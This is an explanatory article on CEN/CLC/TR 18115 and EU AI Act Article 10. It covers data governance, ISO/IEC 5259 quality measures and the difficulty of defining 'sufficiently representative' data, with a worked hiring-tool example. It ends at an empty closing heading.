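# CEN/CLC/TR 18115: the European technical report on data governance and quality for AI

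## What the report is and the law it was written for

CEN/CLC/TR 18115, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), is a technical report of just over 60 pages on the data that go into AI systems. It was written by JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. CENELEC is responsible for electrical engineering. The members of both bodies are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The report surveys the European laws that affect data used in AI, the international standards that deal with the same matters, and the links between the two. Its three subjects are data governance (roughly, who has authority over data), data quality (how well data meet their users' needs) and the properties that data sets need for unbiased evaluation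 and testing.

A company cannot comply with TR 18115 because the report contains no requirements, which standards writers mark with the word "shall". If a firm advertised its hiring software as compliant with the report, the claim would be meaningless, since the report contains no test that the software could fail. A standard usually also lists normative references, which are other documents that the reader must apply in order to apply the standard. Clause 2 of the report, where that list would appear, states that there are none and notes that users "can apply the standards listed depending on their context of use".

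The introduction covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Open Data Directive, the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the AI Act, along with the EU's data strategy and some Council of Europe work on algorithms and human rights. CEN-CENELEC give the AI Act the closest attention, singling out Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Technical reports, standards and the presumption of conformity

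European standards bodies issue several types of document, though people tend to call them all "standards". CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables* defines a technical report (TR) as an informative document, and CEN describes its purpose as "information and transfer of knowledge". A technical specification is normative, but it is meant for fields where the state of the art is still too unstable for a full standard, and national standards that conflict with it may stay in place. Every national member must adopt a European Standard (EN, or prEN while it is a draft) as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

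Even a European standard (EN) is voluntary for companies. It gains legal weight only as a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the European Ombudsman, this arrangement dates from 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how standards come to support the AI Act. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. The bodies draft and publish the standard, while Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with an annex that maps each legal requirement to clauses of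 the standard. From then on, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats it as meeting the legal requirements unless an authority proves otherwise.

Under Article 40(1) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a cited standard dealt with bias checks but left out gaps in the data, a provider who followed it would have the presumption for bias but would still have to demonstrate compliance on gaps some other way.

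TR 18115 is a technical report, not a European Standard (EN), so it cannot become a harmonised standard, and following its advice does not shift the burden of proof.

### Article 10

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strictest product requirements. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, systems that score exams, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. The article covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they keep back for a final check.

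The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so the wording in force differs slightly from the wording JTC 21 had in 2024. The account below uses the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*.

Paragraph 2 obliges providers to apply "data governance and management practices appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. It has eight points on what those practices must concern:

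- (a) the relevant design choices;
- (b) how the data were collected and where they came from, and for personal data the original purpose of collection;
- (c) preparation of the data, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation;
- (d) assumptions, in particular about what the data measure and stand for;
- (e) whether the necessary data sets are available, large enough and suitable;
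- (f) an examination for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits;
- (g) measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified under (f);
- (h) gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them.

All eight points are about process. Point (e) sets no minimum number of records, and point (g) sets no measure of bias and no threshold above which a bias is too large. Point (d) may be the hardest to satisfy honestly. A developer who trains a recruitment tool on past hiring decisions is assuming that those decisions measured competence, and point (d) requires the developer to state that assumption. Point (f) puts special weight on cases where outputs influence later inputs, as would happen if the developer retrained the recruitment tool each year on the people it had helped to select.

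Paragraph 3 sets requirements for the data themselves. Data sets must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, representative enough for it, and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom customers will use the system. A provider may meet these criteria with one data set or a combination, so a data set that has too few older applicants can still be used if another makes up the difference.

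The article requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The European Commission omits these qualifiers from the plain-language summary it prints above the article, describing the data sets only as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". No large data set could meet that description. The Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force, so the qualifiers still apply.

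Under paragraph 4, data sets must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires it. A CV-sorting tool built on French applications might satisfy paragraph 3 for France but fail to meet paragraph 4 when its maker sells it for use in Poland, where qualifications and career paths differ.

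Paragraph 6 is for high-risk systems whose developers do not train a model at all, for instance an expert system that draws its conclusions by logical inference from knowledge that specialists have encoded. There the data rules apply only to the testing data sets. (The Commission's summary is loose on this point too: it extends the requirements to "all datasets", even where no model training is involved.)

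In the 2024 Act, paragraph 5 allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to find and correct bias. To find out whether a tool treats an ethnic group worse than others, a provider generally has to know who belongs to that group, and data protection law restricts this kind of information. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, deletes the paragraph and moves the permission to a new Article 4a.

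The conditions are the same as before. Processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider has to limit re-use, apply up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has run out, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why the processing was necessary.

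Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, without obliging any of them to look for bias. This is because, according to the recitals of the European Union's regulation, a deployer's actions can cause harmful bias, and such bias can also arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The recitals give the example of a scoring tool for permit or licence applications that in effect shuts some groups out of a public service.

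The other edits to Article 10 follow from this move. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the original paragraph 1, and the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces the original paragraph 6. Set beside the amending text of the European Union, they show how little else changed:

| Paragraph | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
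| 10(1) | Data sets must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 5 | Data sets must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 and in Article 4a(1) |
| 10(2), 10(3), 10(4) | As described above | No change |
| 10(5) | Exceptional use of sensitive data by providers of high-risk systems | Deleted; now Article 4a(1), with wider access under Article 4a(2) |
| 10(6) | For systems without model training, paragraphs 2 to 5 apply only to testing data | For systems without model training, paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 and Article 4a(1) apply only to testing data |

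So the wording of the practices and quality criteria that JTC 21 was writing about in 2024 is unchanged, and only citations of Article 10(5) are out of date. Two other changes affect where and when Article 10 applies. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, where those laws already give equivalent protection. The regulation also postponed the date from which many high-risk obligations apply, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported.

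### How the report came about

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Inside it, a temporary team called ad hoc group 5 worked on data under the title "Data governance & quality for AI". That title already appears in a figure that the CEN-CENELEC report borrows from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The figure comes from a report that the Centre produced after a workshop in June 2022. The project is therefore probably older than the Commission's formal request for standards of 2023. Ad hoc group 5 later became Working Group 3 (WG 3), a permanent group for engineering aspects, and the title gained the words "within the European context".

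The 2023 request covered ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. The second was the governance and quality of the data sets used to build AI systems. BSI, the British standards body, put the proposal for TR 18115 out for comment as *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. The proposal cites that second subject as part of the report's remit. The report's stated purpose is to survey the topic while "emphasizing the need to follow the TR with some pretty specific ENs" (European standards).

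According to its proposal, TR 18115 was planned as a survey to lay the groundwork for other documents, which were expected to supply binding detail later. This suggests that it was not a draft standard that failed to win agreement, which CEN's *Technical Reports* explains is how some TRs originate. The published scope no longer mentions the Commission's request or the proposal's promise to highlight "risk mitigation and trustworthiness in AI".

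BSI's page has no date. The German standards body opened its national project for the report on 19 April 2024, according to DIN's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, but this is not the start date of the European project. In June 2024 CEN-CENELEC sent the final draft to its national members for a vote, with a warning on the cover not to call it a technical report yet. The AI Act had not yet appeared in the Official Journal, and the draft lists it as "2024 upcoming final version". The Act entered into force on 1 August, CEN approved the report on 30 September, and it was published in the first week of November.

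Little seems to have changed between June and November. The clause headings are the same. One difference is that the November title of a figure relating the AI Act to two international quality standards adds the words "eliciting new requirements to be harmonized". This fits the proposal's description of the report as a source of material for later standards.

Several of the standards the report describes were still under preparation when it was published, according to its footnotes. CEN-CENELEC advise readers to check the current stage of each one on ISO's website.

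### What can be read without buying it

National standards bodies and online shops sell the report. Slovenia's standards institute issued it unchanged in February 2025 under its own number, so some catalogues date it to that year. A free sample of the Slovenian edition contains the foreword, introduction, scope, definitions, abbreviations and most of clause 5, which describes the Joint Research Centre's workshop and a series of international standards. The sample ends partway through clause 5.3.2.12, on the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

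Clauses 6 to 12 run from page 24 to page 61 and make up well over half of the document. They include chapters on data governance, data quality and testing, followed by Italian and Spanish public-sector examples, a discussion of ethics and a healthcare case. The only public information about these clauses is the contents list and the titles of the figures and tables. We can tell from a title such as "Data governance framework" that the report has a diagram of one, but not what the diagram contains.

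The shop iTeh has added its own overview and questions and answers around the excerpt from CEN-CENELEC. These call the document a "standard" and recommend it to auditors who assess compliance with the AI Act. The scope clause, however, describes an overview for developers, researchers, public agencies and other interested parties. It is not aimed at auditors and contains no criteria for an audit.

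## What the report means by data governance and data quality

CEN-CENELEC wrote very few of the definitions in TR 18115 themselves. They took most of them from standards by ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, and some from IEEE, an association of engineers. That suits a report that aims to promote a common language, although the standards come from different fields and the joins sometimes show. The word "process" has two entries. Under general terms it is a set of activities that turns inputs into outputs, and under data governance it is a course of events that occurs while a computer program runs. Four of the borrowed definitions are central:

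| Term | Meaning in TR 18115 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Exercising and enforcing authority over how data are defined, produced and used | IEEE 7005:2021 |
| Data management | A disciplined process of planning for data and looking after them throughout their life cycle | IEEE 7005:2021 |
| Data quality | How far the characteristics of data meet stated and implied needs under specified conditions | ISO/IEC 25012:2008 |
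| Dataset | A collection of data with a shared format and content relevant to a goal | ISO/IEC 22989:2022, as modified in ISO/IEC 5259-2 |

### Governance and management

Governance is authority over data, and management is the work people do on them. For example, a company may want software that ranks job applicants. Its board governs the data when it decides that staff may train the software on old applications and makes one director answerable for the results. The data team manages the data when it removes duplicates and corrects dates.

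The IEEE definition does not specify who holds the authority. Part 5 of ISO/IEC 5259, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), does so for organisations. A governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the strategy for data quality, makes sure there is a budget for it and oversees the managers. The managers carry out the strategy, monitor data quality and answer to the governing body. Below them, an operational layer does the daily work.

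According to ISO/IEC, this is worth spelling out because data for machine learning often come from many third parties, or from web searches and social media posts. If a model makes a wrong prediction because of an anomaly in data from several sensors, it may be hard to tell which party is responsible. Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is less helpful here because it defines data governance almost circularly, as the system by which the use of data "is governed".

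CEN-CENELEC apply the term "data governance" to Europe as a whole as well as to companies. One diagram in the report is titled "Data governance flow at European level", and the introduction gives EU accessibility law as a good example because it combines a Europe-wide view with monitoring in each country. They suggest taking the same approach to large applications of AI.

They also include three national examples. Going by the titles, two are Italian: the government's strategy programme on AI, and an agency's application of a "data quality model for public administrations". The third is Spain's Data Office, listed under data governance. The Italian strategy is probably one of the national AI strategies that, according to the introduction, a 2018 EU plan strongly encouraged. The agency's model may well be ISO/IEC 25012. *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Natale,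 2024) describes its family of standards as widely used in Italy.

### The ten-stage life cycle

Many data life cycles are in circulation, some for quality, some for bias and some for governance, and people without the right background can misread them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 8183, offers a single framework to hold them together. CEN-CENELEC use its ten stages as their definition of the data life cycle. The company with the hiring tool would go through them roughly as follows:

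| Stage | Hiring tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Idea conception | The company decides to rank applications with software |
| 2. Business requirements | It sets out what the tool must do and for which jobs |
| 3. Data planning | Staff decide which records they need |
| 4. Data acquisition | They extract 1,000 old applications from the archive |
| 5. Data preparation | They clean and label the records |
| 6. Building a model | They train the model and check it |
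| 7. System deployment | They install the tool for recruiters |
| 8. System operation | The tool ranks new applications |
| 9. Data decommissioning | The company deletes, archives or repurposes the records |
| 10. System decommissioning | It retires the tool |

Stages 1, 2 and 10 concern the whole system, while the other seven concern its data. ISO/IEC separate stages 9 and 10 because switching off a system does nothing to its data. If the company retired the tool but left the old applications on a server, it would have completed stage 10 and skipped stage 9. Not every system needs every stage, and an organisation can combine some of them.

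### Single items and whole datasets

A data item is the smallest identifiable unit of data, such as an applicant's date of birth. A record is a set of related items, such as one application, and the dataset is all the applications together. A dataset can be unsuitable even when every item in it is correct.

ISO/IEC 25012, the 2008 standard from which CEN-CENELEC take their definition of data quality, has 15 quality characteristics. Natale, who chairs an Italian commission on software engineering and is a member of WG 3, sets out its three groups:

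- **Inherent** characteristics belong to the data themselves: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (whether the data are up to date).
- **System-dependent** characteristics depend on the technology that holds the data: availability, portability and recoverability.
- **Characteristics of both kinds** are accessibility, compliance, confidentiality, efficiency, precision, traceability and understandability.

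An accurate date of birth is accurate on any computer, but it is only available while the server works.

A characteristic can't be quantified until someone attaches a measure to it, meaning a variable that takes a value. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25024, supplies 63 measures. ISO/IEC 5259-2 reuses 42 of them, some unchanged and some adapted for AI. The contents list of its European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes 14 of the 15 older characteristics, all except confidentiality, and nine new ones, for a total of 23.

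Natale presents the nine as characteristics of datasets:

- **Representativeness** is how well a dataset represents the population under study.
- **Balance**, as *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) explains it, describes how entities or their attributes are distributed within a dataset.
- **Relevance** is how suitable a dataset is for a specific problem.
- **Diversity** concerns whether the samples differ enough from one another, and **similarity** whether they are suitably alike in the features that matter.
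- **Timeliness** concerns the delay between an event and the moment when data about it are ready for use.
- **Effectiveness** has measures for labels and for the size of categories.
- **Auditability** has a measure based on audited records.
- **Identifiability**, which Natale classes as a legal matter, has a ratio of its own.

According to ISO/IEC, the older data quality characteristics were not enough because earlier standards were written for organisations that produced data for a purpose they already knew. People who build machine learning models generally search for and collect data that others have produced, and data that meet the requirements of one project may not meet those of the next. For example, an archive of old job applications may have served the personnel department well but may not be suitable for training a model.

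The two kinds of quality are less clearly separated than Natale's account suggests. ISO/IEC's Part 5 lists accuracy, consistency and precision as characteristics of datasets, assigns auditability and identifiability to the other kind, and places effectiveness in both. This is understandable, since one can ask whether a single date is accurate or what share of all the dates are. The useful distinction is between faults that someone could find by inspecting records one at a time and faults that appear only across the whole collection.

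Measures are the business of Part 2 alone. The series as a whole covers the following:

| Part of ISO/IEC 5259 | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concepts, vocabulary and examples |
| 2 | A data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting results |
| 3 | Requirements and guidance for managing and continually improving data quality |
| 4 | Common approaches to ensuring the quality of training and evaluation data, including how to label them |
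| 5 | A framework for governing bodies to direct and oversee the work |
| 6 | A technical report on presenting the results visually |

Part 3 provides a reference process that each organisation can adapt, without prescribing detailed processes or measures. Part 4 gives guidelines for several types of machine learning, including supervised learning, where people label the examples, and unsupervised learning, where they do not.

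TR 18115 summarises the first five parts. Parts 2 and 5 were still final drafts when it was written. Part 2 became an international standard in November 2024, the month TR 18115 came out, and CEN and CENELEC adopted Parts 1 and 2 as European Standards in May 2025.

### A worked example

Of the company's 1,000 old applications, 900 came from men and 100 from women. Every entry is correct in 990 of them, and no record has an empty field. The company intends to use the tool on applicants, half of whom are women. The final draft of Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) calls the 1,000 records the target data, whose quality the company measures, and the future applicants the target population, about whom the model will make inferences.

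Suppose the company requires that at least 98% of records are correct, no fields are empty, the share of women is within five percentage points of their share in the target population, and the numbers of men and women are roughly equal. The calculations below are simple proportions, not the formulas in ISO/IEC 5259-2.

| Characteristic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99% | Pass |
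| Completeness of records | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100% | Pass |
| Representativeness | 10% women, against 50% in the target population | Fail |
| Balance | 900 men to 100 women, or 9 to 1 | Fail |
| Relevance | Not a matter of these counts | Depends on whether the old applications were for similar jobs |

The records in this case are neither representative nor balanced, but these are different properties. In a trade where one applicant in ten is a woman, the same records would be representative but still unbalanced.

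Correcting the ten faulty records would raise accuracy to 100% but would not fix the shortage of women. To reach equal numbers, the company could find another 800 applications from women, or discard 800 from men and be left with only 200 records. It could also cheat by copying each woman's application eight times. That would give 900 records for each sex, but the model would still learn from only 100 women. Checking how similar the samples are could reveal the copies.

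Overall accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If all ten faulty records belong to women, the error rate is 10% for women and zero for men, but overall accuracy is still 99%.

The same skew would distort a test. A model that is right about 95% of men and 50% of women would score 90.5% on test data with nine men to every woman, but only 72.5% on the real applicants. Unbiased evaluation, the third subject of TR 18115, requires avoiding this kind of error.

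The word "complete" can mislead in such cases. Data engineers often use it for records with no gaps, but under the AI Act, according to *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), it also refers to how well the data covers populations. The company's dataset has no empty fields, but a representative dataset of the same size would have 400 more women.

Plain ratios also don't show how precise an estimate is. Natale describes the current models as predominantly deterministic and suggests that statistical methods could extend the dataset measures in future. In the hiring example, if the company estimated a hiring rate of 50% from a random sample of 100 women, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. For a random sample of 900 men with the same rate, it would be about 3 points. The company would therefore know the rate for women much less precisely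 than the rate for men, regardless of whether past hiring was fair.

Whether the shortage of women in the data counts as poor data quality depends on the definition. Under the ISO/IEC definition in Part 1, data has quality if it meets "the organization's data requirements for a specified context". Read literally, that would not count the shortage as poor quality if the company had never written down a requirement about women. The older definition, which CEN-CENELEC chose, includes implied needs. If half of the applicants are women, the tool arguably has an implied need for data about women, even if nobody at the company stated it.

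### The 2022 workshop

CEN-CENELEC apply the same distinction to the research they build on. In June 2022, the Joint Research Centre ran a two-day online workshop with CEN and CENELEC to find out what standards AI data needed. *Data Quality Requirements for Inclusive, Non-Biased and Trustworthy AI* (Balahur, Jenet and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 178 participants from 36 countries, 137 of them from 21 EU member states. The private sector had the largest share, at 36%, while civil society, including trade unions and some individuals, made up 4%, which is very little for a workshop on inclusive and unbiased AI.

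Two general sessions dealt with creating and documenting datasets and with examining and reducing bias. The others covered six sectors:

- education and employment;
- law enforcement and the public sector;
- finance;
- media, including social media and recommender systems;
- medicine and healthcare;
- industrial automation and robotics.

Balahur and colleagues give evidence that both kinds of quality matter. They cite an experiment by Reale and colleagues in which correcting 10% of mislabelled samples by hand improved performance about as much as doubling the dataset. They also cite research showing that many popular datasets contain few or no people from certain minority groups, which relabelling would not fix.

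The medical panel wanted standards common to all sectors first, with medical guidance to supplement them where necessary. It also asked for guidance on estimating how large a dataset needs to be, and on anonymising patient data without losing the details needed to measure bias. For data quality it proposed eight "modules", each of which would need its own measures. CEN-CENELEC list seven of them and sort those into two groups:

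| Medical panel's modules | Place in TR 18115 |
|---|---|
| Legal compliance; completeness and correctness; currentness; consistency within and between datasets | Inherent data quality, to which CEN-CENELEC add accuracy and credibility |
| Representativeness; balancedness; avoidance of bias | Dataset quality |
| Separation of training and testing data | Not in the list |

The sorting is rough. CEN-CENELEC treat compliance as inherent, but in ISO/IEC 25012 it also depends on the system. Consistency between datasets is hardly a property of a single item. Avoidance of bias is not one of the nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2. The panel described representativeness and balance as closely related to avoiding bias, which is perhaps better understood as their aim.

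The missing module, on separating training data from testing data, is harder to classify. If scans of one patient appear in both, a model may do well in the test partly because it has already seen that patient. This can happen even if every scan is accurate and both datasets are representative. Balahur and colleagues report that the panel wanted the data kept separate from initial development through post-market monitoring. CEN-CENELEC may return to this in clause 8, whose title mentions testing and evaluation.

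## Where international data standards fall short of Article 10

Figure 5 of TR 18115 relates the AI Act to ISO/IEC 5259-2 and to ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 quality model for AI systems that covers properties such as robustness and transparency. After the June 2024 draft, CEN-CENELEC added words about "new requirements to be harmonized" to the figure's title, which suggests that JTC 21 thought the two standards did not yet cover everything in the Act. Only the figure's title is public, so we can't tell what JTC 21 thought was missing.

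The free part of the report has no clause-by-clause comparison of Article 10 with any standard, and its brief remarks on how well the standards fit the law are mostly favourable. According to CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC 25059 "satisfies a lot of characteristics mentioned in the AI Act", such as usability and interoperability, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 satisfies needs for representativeness and bias control. The introduction also makes consistent terms and definitions a goal for future European standards. This is a sensible goal, but developers would still need to know how representative a dataset has to be, which a definition of representativeness does not specify.

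CEN-CENELEC also quote the report on the 2022 workshop, which said that international standards "can be used at European level (also as harmonized standards)". This means that CEN and CENELEC may adopt an ISO/IEC text instead of writing their own, but it does not establish that the text covers what the law requires. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the Act, which was then still a proposal. It found that the international standards "partially cover" the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

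### Matching Article 10 to ISO/IEC 5259

Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis (2024), of Trinity College Dublin, examined data in more detail in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements*. They first split Article 10 into its smallest separate requirements. For example, the opening of paragraph 2, on suitable governance and management practices, became one requirement, and point (a), on design choices, became another. For each requirement, they recorded its main subject and how binding it was, then listed the concepts it contained. They looked for each concept among the definitions in Article 3 of the Act and listed the missing ones separately.

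They treated provisions of ISO/IEC 5259 in the same way and linked the two sets using SKOS, a web vocabulary for recording how concepts relate. A provision of the standard could satisfy a legal requirement fully or partly. They also noted differences in definitions and binding force, and the cost of compliance.

In the slides for their talk, Aiyankovil and colleagues give the following counts:

| Item | Count |
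|---|---|
| Separate requirements in Article 10 | 22 |
| Terms in those requirements that the Act does not define | 74, including 44 activities |
| Concepts defined in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 5259 | 22, none of which coincides with a definition in the Act |
| Requirements and other normative statements in ISO/IEC 5259 | At least 135 |

Article 10 has, on average, more than three undefined terms per requirement. Providers must attend to the data collection process, for example, but the Act does not define what it includes.

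Aiyankovil and colleagues attribute the 135 statements to Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 on one slide and to Part 2 on the next. Part 3 is almost certainly right. They do not repeat the count in the full paper, but the ISO/IEC provisions they discuss there concern data specifications, staff competence, resources and audits, which are management matters and belong to Part 3.

The researchers also report different results on the slides and in the paper. On the slides, they report no direct alignment between Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259, only some conceptual similarity, but in the paper's abstract they report "instances of direct alignment". The one instance they describe, between AI system transparency and data quality management, is weak because transparency is the subject of Article 13, not Article 10. They also conclude that meeting the legal concept satisfies the standard, whereas a provider needs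 to know whether meeting the standard satisfies the law. Elsewhere in the paper, they rate this pair, like the other five in the same table, as only a partial match.

Some of those pairs are odd. The researchers match algorithmic bias mitigation with competence management, which concerns staff skills, and they record the Act's rule on bias as a "should", although Article 10 is binding. They left evaluating the mapping for future work. The negative result on the slides is the more credible of the two, but the individual pairings are not a sound basis for a company's compliance.

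Even the negative result is weaker evidence than it seems, because one-to-one matches between 22 broad requirements and 135 narrower statements would be rare however good the standard was. For example, Article 10 covers annotation, labelling, cleaning and other data preparation in a single point, which several ISO/IEC provisions might satisfy together. Aiyankovil and colleagues recognise this problem, consider the usual simple table of articles and clauses inadequate, and plan a many-to-many mapping instead.

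The Act is also part of the difficulty because it leaves some terms undefined, so standards have no definitions to match. The researchers suggest using ISO/IEC 5259 to propose definitions for these terms, which would help to explain the law.

### Turning "should" into "must"

The Trinity researchers also proposed a remedy, which they call profiling. In *Harmonizing AI Data Governance*, Aiyankovil and Lewis (2024) look for provisions of ISO/IEC 5259 that overlap with the Act, rewrite recommendations as obligations, and check the result against both texts. For example, where ISO/IEC write that an organisation "should" have processes to monitor, evaluate and improve data quality, the profiled version is that the AI provider "must" have them. Their other example makes the same change to a sentence about staff skills. They would also link each compliance activity, such as a data audit, to the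 legal obligation it serves, so that an auditor could trace one to the other.

The JRC's policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) points out that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, so someone has to turn the advice into requirements. Replacing "organisation" with "AI provider" also puts the duty on the party that has to comply with Article 10.

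But the verb is not the main obstacle. ISO/IEC 5259 already contains binding provisions, including one, quoted in the mapping paper by Aiyankovil and colleagues, under which an organisation "shall" set out its data requirements in a specification and check that they cover the intended use. Profiling would not change that provision. On their slides, the researchers also report no "direct normative differences", which apparently means that they found no pair of requirements that differed only in binding force. If so, changing the verb alone would not produce any matches.

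The profiled text could also be easy to satisfy. Suppose the company with the hiring tool checks its records every month and raises the share of correct ones from 99% to 99.5%. It has monitored, evaluated and improved its data quality, as the rewritten sentence requires, but women still make up only 10% of the records.

Commentary can also add requirements to the law. Aiyankovil and Lewis write that the Act requires regular data quality assessments, but Article 10 has no such rule. The closest provision is point (e), which calls for an assessment of whether the necessary data are available, sufficient and suitable. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC's text of Part 2 "without any modification".

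### What counts as "sufficiently representative"

Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative", and ISO/IEC 5259-2 has a measure called the representativeness ratio. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, show how far such measures go. Most of those in ISO/IEC 25024 and ISO/IEC 5259 have the form

X = A / B

where B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and A is the number that fulfil it. The standards leave open how to decide what counts towards A. The measure of syntactic accuracy, for instance, is the share of data items with syntactically accurate values, but ISO/IEC give no method for telling whether a value is syntactically accurate. According to Jung and colleagues, this is why hardly anyone uses the measures.

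Some measures, such as counts of missing values, need only the data. Others need a parameter, such as the permitted range of a value, which an expert can set or software can learn from clean reference data. A few depend on human judgement, and Jung and colleagues conclude that no program can automate them. They built an open-source library that calculates 20 of the other measures. In their experiments, both the scores and the performance of machine learning models fell as they added more errors to the data.

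That is useful for finding errors and missing values. But the 20 measures cover accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness and timeliness, not representativeness.

Measuring representativeness involves choices that the data cannot settle. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) raise the questions of what the target population is, which attributes matter and how to measure the match. They also distinguish between a sample that mirrors the target population and one that covers the range of possible cases. In the hiring example, half of the future applicants are women. Suppose the company can choose between three new datasets and is considering three rules for judging them:

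| Dataset | Share of women within 5 percentage points of 50% | Share of women at least four-fifths of 50% | At least 300 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, 400 from women | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 500 records, 250 from women | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3,000 records, 900 from women | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each dataset passes one or two of the three rules. The rules about shares test whether the data match the proportions among applicants, while the minimum number tests whether the data include enough women for the model to learn from. An engineer could reasonably defend any of these rules.

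Each rule can also miss gaps in representation. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a dataset could leave out a group that makes up 4% of applicants and still pass. Checking one attribute at a time can miss gaps in how attributes combine. If half of the applicants are women and a quarter are over 50, a dataset of 1,000 people with 500 women and 250 over-50s matches both shares exactly, even if all the over-50s are men.

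Article 10 specifies neither the rule nor the threshold. Natale links the most relevant measures to a threshold for the level of quality achieved but does not suggest a figure. Profiling could make calculating the ratio compulsory without fixing the result that a dataset must reach. The provider therefore has to choose the rule and the threshold. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions on compliance with the Act, including this one for providers: "How did you statistically measure representativeness?" Other questions concern whether the test data reflect realistic applicant pools and the region where employers will use the system.

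A single threshold for all high-risk systems would probably be a mistake. The amount of data a model needs about a group depends on how much that group differs from others in ways that matter to the task, and the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm errors could do. A standard could instead regulate how providers choose and justify their thresholds.

### What harmonised standards need to add

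The JRC recommends something close to this. It accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. For data, it wants standards to contain explicit criteria for choosing quality metrics and to specify the evidence providers need to show that their choices are suitable and effective. Under such a standard, the hiring company might still set its own tolerance for the share of women, but it would have to support that figure, perhaps with tests of the model's error rates for each sex. An assessor could find the evidence inadequate.

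The JRC's most basic objection to international standards is that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman, she loses the chance of a job, but a company with plenty of other good applicants may lose almost nothing. The tool's data could therefore pass a quality process designed around the company's objectives. The JRC wants providers to tailor their data measures to the risks they identify under the Act's separate rules on risk management.

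International standards also tend to focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates individual systems. A company might have well-trained staff, clear responsibilities and regular audits but still sell a tool trained on unsuitable data. The JRC therefore wants harmonised standards to cover each product from conception until after release, including the problems that faulty data cause during use.

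In 2024 the JRC noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. A provider that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model may know little about the data used to train that model. The JRC says that the new standards should cover high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models and take account of the growing complexity of data provenance.

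Its researchers also warn that a standard with too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if the requirements were abstract. This is another reason to doubt profiling, since turning every recommendation in ISO/IEC 5259 into an obligation would add requirements without making any of them more precise.

The brief presents its authors' views, not an official Commission position, and does not include a clause-by-clause test of ISO/IEC 5259. It also does not reject international standards. According to the brief, a small number of standards, mostly written in Europe, will probably contain the core requirements and refer to other documents for detail.

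### Practice without agreed criteria

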